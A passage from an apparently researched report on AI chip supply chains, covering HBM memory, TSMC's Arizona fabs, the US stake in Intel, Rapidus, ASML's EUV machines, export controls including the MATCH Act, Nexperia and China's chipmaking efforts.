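Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the markets for both. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports estimates that SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

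Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter revenue from HBM at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein derived these figures from South Korean export statistics, so they are rough. SK Hynix had trouble getting customers to approve its newest generation, HBM4, and moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime. A new competitor would have even more trouble with HBM4.

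Memory of all kinds was scarce in 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter, to over $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80%. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) describes long-term agreements with 14 major customers.

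American cloud companies were first in line for memory. They had finished negotiating multi-year supply contracts and then ordered more server memory, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Price caps in such contracts cover about half of the memory customers buy. PC and phone makers could hardly afford further price increases, and the market researcher TrendForce expected contract prices, including those for HBM, to rise by another 15–20% in the fourth quarter.

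A government that buys finished Nvidia accelerators gets the memory included, through Nvidia's supply contracts. If it backs its own accelerator instead, it has to buy the memory separately, as a new customer placing a small order with manufacturers that have already promised much of their output to others.

### How Russia lost its processors in 2022

Russia shows the risk of designing chips but relying on a foreign fab to make them. Two of its companies, Baikal Electronics and MCST, designed the Baikal and Elbrus processors, partly so that government offices could stop using Intel and AMD. TSMC made the chips, mostly with its 28-nanometre process, and 16-nanometre versions were planned.

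On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Russia. Taiwan joined the restrictions, and TSMC stopped supplying the processors. Taiwan later barred sales to Russia of most chips that run faster than 25 megahertz, about the speed of a personal computer from 1990. The Russian companies kept their designs and engineers and could sell processors already in the country, but they lost their source of new wafers.

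MCST considered moving production to Mikron, a fab near Moscow. Mikron's most advanced established process was 90-nanometre, and a designer can't simply send it a file meant for TSMC, because each design follows the rules of one particular process. The engineers would have had to redesign the processor, and at 90 nanometres it would have covered roughly ten times the area. By the formula above, a chip that large would also have had a much lower yield. (Huawei lost TSMC in 2020, but had a more capable domestic manufacturer to turn to.)

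Baikal and Elbrus are central processors and could not have replaced AI accelerators anyway. For AI, Russia relies on Nvidia chips that companies bought before the invasion or have obtained through intermediaries since. One of the largest known machines from before the invasion, which the internet company Yandex switched on in 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s. Trade records from 2024 show that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months. If each server held eight H100s, the shipments would have included nearly 9,000 accelerators, which would take about four and a half years to complete the large training run calculated earlier.

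Intermediaries could obtain Nvidia's accelerators because many buyers around the world own them. New Baikal processors were unavailable even to intermediaries because TSMC, their only manufacturer, had stopped making them. Relying on a national design made at one foreign fab can therefore leave a state worse off when supplies are cut off than relying on a popular foreign product.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

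The United States designs most of the world's AI chips, so it has the same weakness on a far larger scale, though its relations with Taiwan are much better. Its main response is to get TSMC to build in Arizona. The first fab there has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. At an average of 1 square centimetre each, these chips would take about 15,000 wafers a month, or fewer if many are small chips for watches.

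TSMC completed the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025, but planned to start moving in equipment only in the last quarter of 2026 and aims for volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment for a third fab is due in September 2027. TSMC expects that fab to make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade. The company broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date.

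Taiwan began making 3-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, so Arizona will get each process four to five years later. Part of the delay comes from construction, but Taiwan's government also wants to keep the newest technology at home. It has to approve TSMC's large foreign investments, and in late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which a process may go abroad only when it is two generations behind Taiwan's best.

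Packaging is further behind. TSMC's Arizona factory can make the processor for one of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, but the wafer must then be shipped across the Pacific for TSMC to join the processor to its memory. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (Electronics360, 2026) reports a planned opening by 2028. TSMC has also signed a ten-year packaging agreement with the American company Amkor, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). Meanwhile, it is building one of the world's largest packaging centres in Chiayi in southern Taiwan, according to *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026).

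Trade policy gives TSMC a reason to keep building in the United States. Under a deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion there, with another $250 billion of Taiwanese investment to bring over the rest of the supply chain. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits that deal for TSMC's latest increase in investment. The deal also tied relief from American chip duties to construction. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month may import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction, but only 30,000 once the fab is finished, so it has to start another fab to keep the larger allowance.

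The United States has gained fabs on its own soil. American law applies to them, and in an emergency the president could use the Defense Production Act to put government orders first. The company remains Taiwanese, and the US government has promised it $6.6 billion in grants but owns no shares in it.

The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* argues that a country can move factories but not "the learning curves". TSMC's first Arizona fab is a partial counterexample, because its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC transferred its know-how by sending experienced staff and copying what had worked. However, the United States did not acquire that know-how, and TSMC will still develop its next process in Taiwan.

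If a war closed the Taiwanese fabs, the staff in Arizona could probably keep making 4-nanometre chips while spare parts and materials lasted. Blackwell chips use a process of that class, so even an ageing fab would be very useful to the United States. But until the packaging plants open, much of the fab's AI output would pile up as unfinished wafers.

### The US government's stake in Intel

Intel already gives the United States much of what TSMC does not, because it is an American company that develops its own leading-edge processes and makes its newest, 18A, in Arizona. In August 2025 the US government also became one of its largest shareholders, buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. The 9.9% stake cost $8.9 billion, according to Intel. The government used money it had already committed, consisting of $5.7 billion in grants awarded but not yet paid and $3.2 billion for a programme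 to make secure chips for the armed forces.

The formal terms of the stake give the government very little control. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. Its strongest right is an option to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51%. This discourages Intel from selling its fabs, which would be the quickest way for the United States to lose a domestic leading-edge manufacturer.

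How the government got the shares shows more about its power. According to shareholder lawsuit documents reported in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said he couldn't predict the consequences of a refusal. Earlier that month, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Whatever the outcome, the government was clearly able to pressure Intel before it owned any shares.

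The shares don't provide customers or capacity either. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran short of capacity. One was planned for Magdeburg, where Germany had offered about €10 billion in subsidies, so a host government can lose a foreign company's fab before it opens. By December 2026, some of Intel's customers were considering buying shares or paying in advance to secure future production, according to *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026). Apart from the military chips, the terms Intel announced in 2025 reserve no production for the government.

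Intel already had the right location, nationality and know-how for the United States before the deal. For AI, it still has to persuade companies such as Nvidia to move large orders from TSMC. Its work for the Pentagon may help, although making a prototype for the armed forces is far from making millions of accelerators. Intel completed a defence-backed prototype programme linked to 18A in July 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*.

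### Japan's attempt to build Rapidus

Japan set up a new company, Rapidus, in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Chitose, Hokkaido, although no Japanese company had made leading-edge processors for many years. By June 2026 the government had provided ¥2.6 trillion (about $17 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

The Japanese government has far stronger rights in Rapidus than the United States has in Intel. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) describes these rights. The government is the largest shareholder and has a golden share that lets it veto decisions such as share transfers and technology partnerships. It normally has about 11.5% of the votes, but its other shares convert into a controlling stake of roughly 60% if the company performs badly. A public agency also owns the buildings and machines and leases them to Rapidus. The government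 plans to pay for more buildings and machines and exchange them for shares.

Rapidus learned its 2-nanometre process from IBM. More than 150 Rapidus engineers trained at a research centre in Albany, New York, and about 80 later returned to Chitose to adapt the process for production. IBM gave up its own fabs in 2015, so it could teach Rapidus how to make a 2-nanometre transistor but had no recent experience of mass-producing advanced chips. Rapidus also scaled back its research in the United States early because of limited funds and time, according to Chiang in *Rapidus scales back US 2nm R&D early, raising timeline and funding concerns*.

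In July 2025 Rapidus presented its first prototype. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) notes that Rapidus's president did not disclose how many of the chips worked. A more serious problem emerged in November 2026. Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Rapidus had not managed to make usable SRAM, the small, fast memory built into a processor. An advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. Rapidus had needed to produce them reliably by the summer to stay on schedule, so it was at least several months late. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, says the company has shown working transistors but that combining them into memory cells seems much harder.

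Rapidus replied that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). In December, it postponed full production of chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later. Its first chips will be standard ones for uses such as cars and robots (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026). A Rapidus executive blamed the delay on growing demands from customers, not the SRAM problem.

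Rapidus is also short of money and orders. It needs roughly ¥5 trillion to reach stable production. The government plans to provide ¥2.9 trillion, and private companies invested ¥168 billion in the February 2026 funding round, which leaves a gap of about ¥1.9 trillion, or $12 billion. By July, over 60 companies were in talks, but none had placed a large order. Customers want to see good yields before they commit, but Rapidus needs their orders to improve its yields. Public orders could help a little, but based on the calculation above, a national AI programme would probably fill only a small part of the fab.

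Japan has gained a Rapidus plant on its own soil and firm control of the company, but not yet the ability to make the chips. It also has a fallback in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, where TSMC runs a fab with Japanese partners. A second fab there should make 3-nanometre chips from around 2028. If Rapidus and TSMC both keep to their plans, Japan's first domestic source of advanced AI processors could well be TSMC. Rapidus would still give Japan some protection against losing TSMC, provided it eventually works.

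### How much power the fabs give Taiwan

Taiwan may have considerable power over the many countries that need TSMC. The World Economic Forum article recommends specialising to gain this kind of power. Taiwan's government has occasionally used it, taking part in the restrictions on Russia and requiring licences for sales to Huawei in 2025.

In September 2025, Taiwan announced controls on chip exports to South Africa because South Africa wanted it to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the controls two days later, after South Africa offered talks. The threat may have led to that offer, but South Africa had few ways to retaliate, and Taiwan would find it much harder to threaten a large customer.

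TSMC depends on the countries it would threaten by withholding chips. Roughly three quarters of its revenue comes from customers in North America. Its machines come largely from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the foreign direct product rule lets the US government decide which foreign customers TSMC may serve. Refusing to supply an American company would be risky for Taiwan, because American suppliers could stop servicing TSMC's machines in Hsinchu and Tainan.

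Energy is another weakness. Taiwan imports over 95% of its energy and shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. It keeps enough liquefied natural gas for about 11 days, and before the 2026 war roughly a third of its supply came from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. A blockade could therefore stop the fabs without damaging them. China claims the island and has practised a blockade in military exercises. Taiwan relies mainly on American weapons and possible American help to deter one.

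Some in Taiwan see the fabs as part of that protection, a "silicon shield". They argue that China would hesitate to attack an industry it needs, and that the United States would have to defend one it can't replace. The first argument has become weaker, since American controls already deny China TSMC's best chips and Beijing is paying for substitutes. The second seems sound for now, but the Arizona plants will gradually reduce America's need for Taiwan's fabs. In 2025 TSMC expected to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips in Arizona once it had built all the fabs then planned. Taiwan therefore has good reason to insist on its N-2 rule.

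The trade talks suggest that Taiwan's fabs won it better terms than a country without fabs would have got, but didn't give it enough power over the United States to avoid promising so much in return. In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the United States should make half of the chips it needs, and Taiwan rejected an equal split. Four months later, Taiwan agreed to the investment terms described above. It kept its newest processes at home and got lower tariffs, but it also promised to help build a US chip industry that could one day make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

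South Korea may have put a similar position to more practical use. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply over 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and companies such as Samsung and SK. If each counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 650,000 H100-equivalents, about three quarters of the 855,000 calculated earlier for a bloc with Europe's share. Nvidia depends on Samsung and SK Hynix for HBM, so it had good reason to keep these customers happy. However, the buyers are paying for the GPUs, and Nvidia might have sold them the same number anyway.

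## The Dutch maker of lithography machines

TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix print the finest patterns on their chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML, a company in Veldhoven, the Netherlands. Since nobody else sells these machines, the Dutch government can stop a country from building a leading-edge fab by refusing an export licence. Some Europeans hope to use this power to obtain American accelerators. So far, the Netherlands has mostly used it to support American policy towards China.

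### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

A lithography machine projects the image of a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

*k* × wavelength ÷ NA.

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor *k* depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25. With a demanding but practical value of 0.3, the formula gives:

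| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), with water between lens and wafer | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| Newest EUV ("High-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

A fab can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

EUV light is hard to produce. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. Each droplet is about a third as wide as a human hair, and a laser hits it twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that is many times hotter than the sun's surface and gives off EUV light.

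Air and glass absorb this light, so the whole process takes place in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors guide the light to the mask, which reflects it, and then shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. If the light reflects 11 times on its way,

0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%

of it arrives. A weak source would make each exposure too slow to be profitable, which is one reason why the technology took so long to leave the laboratory.

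### Why ASML has no competitor

American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV lithography in the 1990s, with money from Intel and other chipmakers. The US government let ASML join that work in 1999 but kept its Japanese rivals out. Nikon built its own prototypes and later gave up. ASML had a prototype in 2001. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML in 2012 to keep the development going, and ASML's customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019.

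A new competitor would have to repeat those 18 years of work, and it would also need suppliers. The mirrors come from a subsidiary of Zeiss, in southern Germany, and ASML owns almost a quarter of that subsidiary. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013, builds the light source in San Diego, so the factory and most of its engineers are under American law even though the owner is Dutch.

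### What 700 machines could produce

In 2025 ASML booked sales of 48 EUV machines for €11.6 billion, an average of about €240 million each. A High-NA machine costs around €350 million.

The Europe 2031 estimate of 700 machines by 2031, enough in theory for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute, builds on work by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. Suppose fabs had 300 machines at the beginning of 2026 and the number rises evenly to 700 by the end of 2031. ASML would have to deliver about 67 a year, 40% more than in 2025. Fabs would have an average of 500 machines for six years, or 3,000 machine-years, and the middle of the forecast's range works out at

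825 gigawatts ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.275 gigawatts per machine per year.

At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, one machine can support the production of nearly 90,000 GPUs a year. About 3.6 machines, costing under €900 million, can support the production of enough GPUs for a gigawatt of data centres a year. Building those data centres costs around €30 billion at the gigafactories' prices. ASML therefore earns little compared with what data centre builders spend, although none of them could get the chips without it.

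These figures assume that nothing except EUV limits production and that every machine is used only for AI chips. If half the capacity went to other chips, as in the more cautious estimate by Europe 2031, one machine could support about 44,000 GPUs a year. The forecast would be too high if ASML failed to expand or AI chips got less than half the capacity.

### Who decides where the machines go

ASML needs a Dutch licence to export an EUV machine. In 2019 it was about to send one to China for the first time, but the Dutch government stopped the sale under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The government has not licensed an EUV export to China since.

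Chinese fabs bought DUV machines instead, and the United States began to press for limits on those too. From September 2023 the Netherlands required licences for ASML's better DUV immersion machines. A month later the United States claimed authority over two slightly older models if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government regained control over licensing those two models in September 2024 by adopting much the same restriction itself, so ASML now applies to The Hague for them instead of Washington.

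Dutch ministers say they act for the Netherlands' own security, and they may well agree with Washington that China's armed forces should not have the best chips. But the timing makes it hard to believe they would have gone this far alone.

### How Washington can constrain a company it doesn't own

The simplest way for Washington to put pressure on ASML is to cut off its supply of light sources. If BIS refused to license exports from San Diego, ASML could not finish new EUV machines and would eventually run out of parts for old ones. But this would hurt Intel and the American customers of TSMC along with everyone else. Washington would rather control where particular machines go, and it has three legal means of doing so.

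The United States can control more foreign-made machines by narrowing the *de minimis* exemption, which normally applies if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of a foreign product's value. In 2023 it lowered the threshold to zero for certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese fabs, so a single controlled part now brings such a machine under American export rules. The foreign direct product rule can reach further, to machines that contain no American parts. When BIS extended that rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own.

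Since October 2022 the United States has also required its citizens and residents to have a licence to support advanced chip production in China, wherever their employer is based. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers there.

ASML could try to replace its American parts, but a new light source would take many years to develop, and BIS could impose restrictions in the meantime.

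### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in Congress in April 2026. It mainly concerns DUV machines, including those already in China. According to IO+, Chinese chipmakers bought over $13 billion worth of these machines between 2024 and early 2026 and now probably run more than 300. Some of them make Huawei's AI chips.

American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap in the controls, and American companies consider it unfair. The original MATCH Act bill would have given the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt the American restrictions. A revised text from the US House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allowed 240 days, with one possible extension of up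 to 60 days.

If an allied government missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's machines. The revised text covers equipment with any controlled American content, as well as equipment containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly all modern machines contain such chips. The department would send the toolmakers' chief executives "is informed" letters, the same kind Anthropic received in June. It could lift the American controls once the ally had matched them, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

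Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that an amended version of the bill dropped some restrictions but kept one on selling ASML's DUV immersion machines anywhere in China. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted a Democratic senator who thought the proposal was too broad and might have to wait. A further version appeared in the annual defence bill later that day. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China is currently allowed to buy.

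The Dutch government has objected strongly to the US bill that would impose new curbs on ASML. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against it in Washington. The EU's trade commissioner wants controls between allies to be "agreed not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that if the bill passes, Sjoerdsma intends to ask Washington not to enforce it and to discuss countermeasures with the EU.

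ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of Chinese sales are at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that ASML earns from servicing machines there. In 2026, China adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might therefore have to break either American or Chinese law.

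It is unclear how much a servicing ban would slow China down. ASML keeps engineers in its customers' fabs full-time to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts think all the machines would stop within a year without these engineers. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for the fabs instead. Parts would be harder to get, though RSLaser, a Beijing company, might supply replacement lasers for DUV machines. China does not yet have a good substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

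*ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief argues the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably true. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and drive ASML out anyway. Both could be right, in which case the bill would lead to a Chinese competitor sooner but keep China's chip production lower until then.

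### Whether Europe could trade machines for chips

Europe 2031 suggests that Europe demand American chips in exchange for ASML's machines. The plan's extra 34 gigawatts would be a fairly small request, since 25 EUV machines could support that much in five years, at 0.275 gigawatts per machine per year.

The threat behind such a demand would be to withhold new machines or to stop servicing old ones.

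If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, fabs would keep making chips with the machines they had, but new fabs would have to wait for equipment. A year without deliveries would leave the industry short of 67 machines, which could have supported about 18 gigawatts of accelerators a year, or 9 if half their capacity went to other chips. Accelerator buyers would probably be affected a year or more after the decision, because machines take months to install and a wafer then takes about three months to finish.

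Stopping service would hurt sooner. Tin dirties the mirror next to the plasma, and the droplet generators wear out, so EUV machines need replacement parts even more often than DUV machines. The estimate that machines would stop within a year is for older equipment in China, and EUV machines might well stop earlier. If they failed at a steady rate over 12 months, fabs would lose half of that year's leading-edge production. Finished chips would keep arriving more or less normally for the first three months. ASML may be able to stop the machines immediately. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company had assured Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

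Halting exports of EUV machines would quickly hurt Europe too. Chipmakers use them to make the accelerators that Europe wants and the processors in its phones, laptops and newer cars. ASML would lose nearly all its EUV income, since the EU accounts for only about 1% of those sales, according to Blackman in *ASML’s warning for Europe*. The United States could respond by withholding light sources, which would leave ASML unable to deliver machines to anyone.

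The threat would also mainly affect the wrong parties. The US government decides on licences for accelerators and Nvidia decides which customers to serve, but most EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. If Europe cut off only the American chipmakers, Intel and Micron, Nvidia could carry on because TSMC makes its processors. To put real pressure on Nvidia, Europe would have to harm Taiwan, which cannot grant what Europe is asking for.

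European governments would find it difficult even to make the decision. National governments decide on export licences, so the Dutch government would have to risk its largest company for a benefit that mostly went to other countries. The EU's anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, allows joint countermeasures, including export restrictions. But a large majority of governments must first agree that a foreign country is coercing the EU, and the procedure takes months. The law is better suited to answering something like the MATCH Act than to demanding chips.

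A quieter bargain seems more realistic, in which Europe would continue to restrict sales to China and the United States would promise in writing to supply accelerators. The Netherlands has already made most of its concessions without getting that promise. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did place it among the countries with the freest access to chips, but Spain and Ireland, which have no lithography industry, got the same access, while 17 other EU members did not. Some Dutch critics therefore accuse their government of wasting Europe's strongest leverage. The MATCH Act would weaken that leverage further, because the Dutch could no longer offer to do voluntarily what American law already forced ASML to do.

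### Supply powers in the revised EU Chips Act

The EU is meanwhile trying to gain more influence over chips at home. Its first Chips Act, from 2023, aimed to double Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030, but the share is still below 10%. In a declared crisis, the act lets the European Commission demand information from companies and require some subsidised factories to fill priority orders first.

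In June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the European Chips Act with the Chips Act 2.0. The new act keeps a section on monitoring and crisis response and gives more attention to design, packaging and demand (European Parliament Research, *Chips act 2.0*, 2026). The Commission justifies the proposal by citing Europe's excessive dependence on other countries and its lack of preparation for a crisis (European Parliament Research, *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)*, 2026). The argument for public coordination is sound, because companies acting separately have little reason to hold stocks or share information for everybody's benefit.

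ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, objects to officials directing supplies. TechNews' *ASML 執行長籲歐盟停止「官僚干預」，扶植本土冠軍企業才是解方* (2026) reports that he asked how the EU could intervene in a supply chain it doesn't have, and that he would rather Europe build up strong companies of its own. ASML told DCD, in *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*, that it had sold "absolutely nothing" in the region so far in 2026, so an order to serve European fabs first would benefit almost no one.

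Fouquet has a commercial interest in keeping officials away from ASML's order book, but he is right about accelerators. The Commission can give orders to a factory in Dresden, but that factory cannot make a Blackwell chip, and TSMC can ignore the Commission at its factories in Taiwan. The Commission's authority would be more useful for the power chips and microcontrollers that European factories make in large numbers, but even these chips often cross a border before they are finished, as the Dutch government found out in 2025.

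### What happened at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, inexpensive chips, such as diodes and transistors, and cars contain hundreds of them. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, but the Chinese company Wingtech owns it. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, though the state did not take ownership. He feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A few days later, a court in Amsterdam suspended the executive and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent manager.

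The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in 2024 and was extending such restrictions to subsidiaries. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its finished chips came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, where the minister's order had no force. Within weeks Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico, and German car makers warned that they would run short of chips. Late in October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the plant had not paid for them.

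After President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, China began to allow exports for civilian use. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, seven weeks after issuing it. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept the chief executive suspended. By then the two halves of the company were working largely against each other, and the Dongguan plant was looking for wafers in China.

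The Dutch government kept the European factories under non-Chinese management, which may have been its main aim. But it did not gain control of a working supply chain, and China could retaliate within days by halting shipments of a part worth a few cents. Seizing ASML would lead to the same problem. A government that took over the assembly halls in Veldhoven would still need mirrors from Germany, light sources from California, and thousands of engineers who could resign. If the United States seized the light-source plant in San Diego, it would still lack the rest of the machine.

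### China's EUV prototype

ASML's importance depends on nobody else learning to build an EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers had finished it early that year, partly by taking older machines apart. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The main difficulty was the optics, which in ASML's machines come from Zeiss. The Chinese government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

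In June 2026, the US commerce secretary told ASML's managers that one of the company's EUV machines might be operating in China, which ASML denies, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. An EUV machine weighs around 180 tonnes and constantly needs ASML's parts and engineers, so a missing one would be hard to overlook and hard to run. Chinese engineers could still learn a lot from a machine that didn't work.

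Making a first chip is also a long way from mass production. ASML took 18 years to get from a prototype machine to chips on sale that were made with its machines. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works, can study existing machines and has hired people who built them. If it made its first chips between 2028 and 2030 and then needed five years to produce reliable machines in quantity, it would have them between 2033 and 2035. Five years is a guess, and a state willing to accept slow, expensive machines could start using them much sooner.

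China would need its first machines for its own fabs, so other countries would probably still depend on ASML for some years afterwards. But the United States is willing to make concessions for Dutch cooperation because it wants to keep China behind, and it will be less willing once China can make its own machines. The Netherlands would do better to ask for written guarantees on accelerators while ASML is still the only supplier.

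## China's attempt to own the whole supply chain

China is the only country trying to build every part of the AI hardware supply chain itself. Its government wanted a strong chip industry long before AI became a priority, but the current effort largely dates from 2020, when the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

### The 2020 cut-off

Until 2020 Huawei worked much as Nvidia does, designing its own chips and having TSMC make them, including the 2019 Ascend 910 accelerator. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei because the chips came from Taiwan and contained little American content. The Commerce Department ended this in May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and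 in August it widened the rule to almost any chip Huawei might buy. TSMC made its last deliveries to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it was running out of processors for its phones.

Russia's chip designers had only an outdated fab to fall back on when they lost access to TSMC, but Huawei had SMIC, a Shanghai chipmaker a few years behind TSMC. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said that export controls forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

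The cut-off also gave SMIC a large customer with no better supplier, which Japan's Rapidus still lacks. Huawei had to order from SMIC while yields were still poor, and SMIC could learn from those orders.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

*Huawei's roadmap to 2031*, a 2026 study by Epoch AI, rates Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, at about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for inference, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI assumes that a 950 with fast memory costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300's advantage shrinks to 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips have equal memory speed per dollar.

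The 950 comes in two versions because a model answers a question in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it generates the answer token by token, rereading its weights from memory for each token. The 950PR is for the first stage, and its memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT, which is for the second stage.

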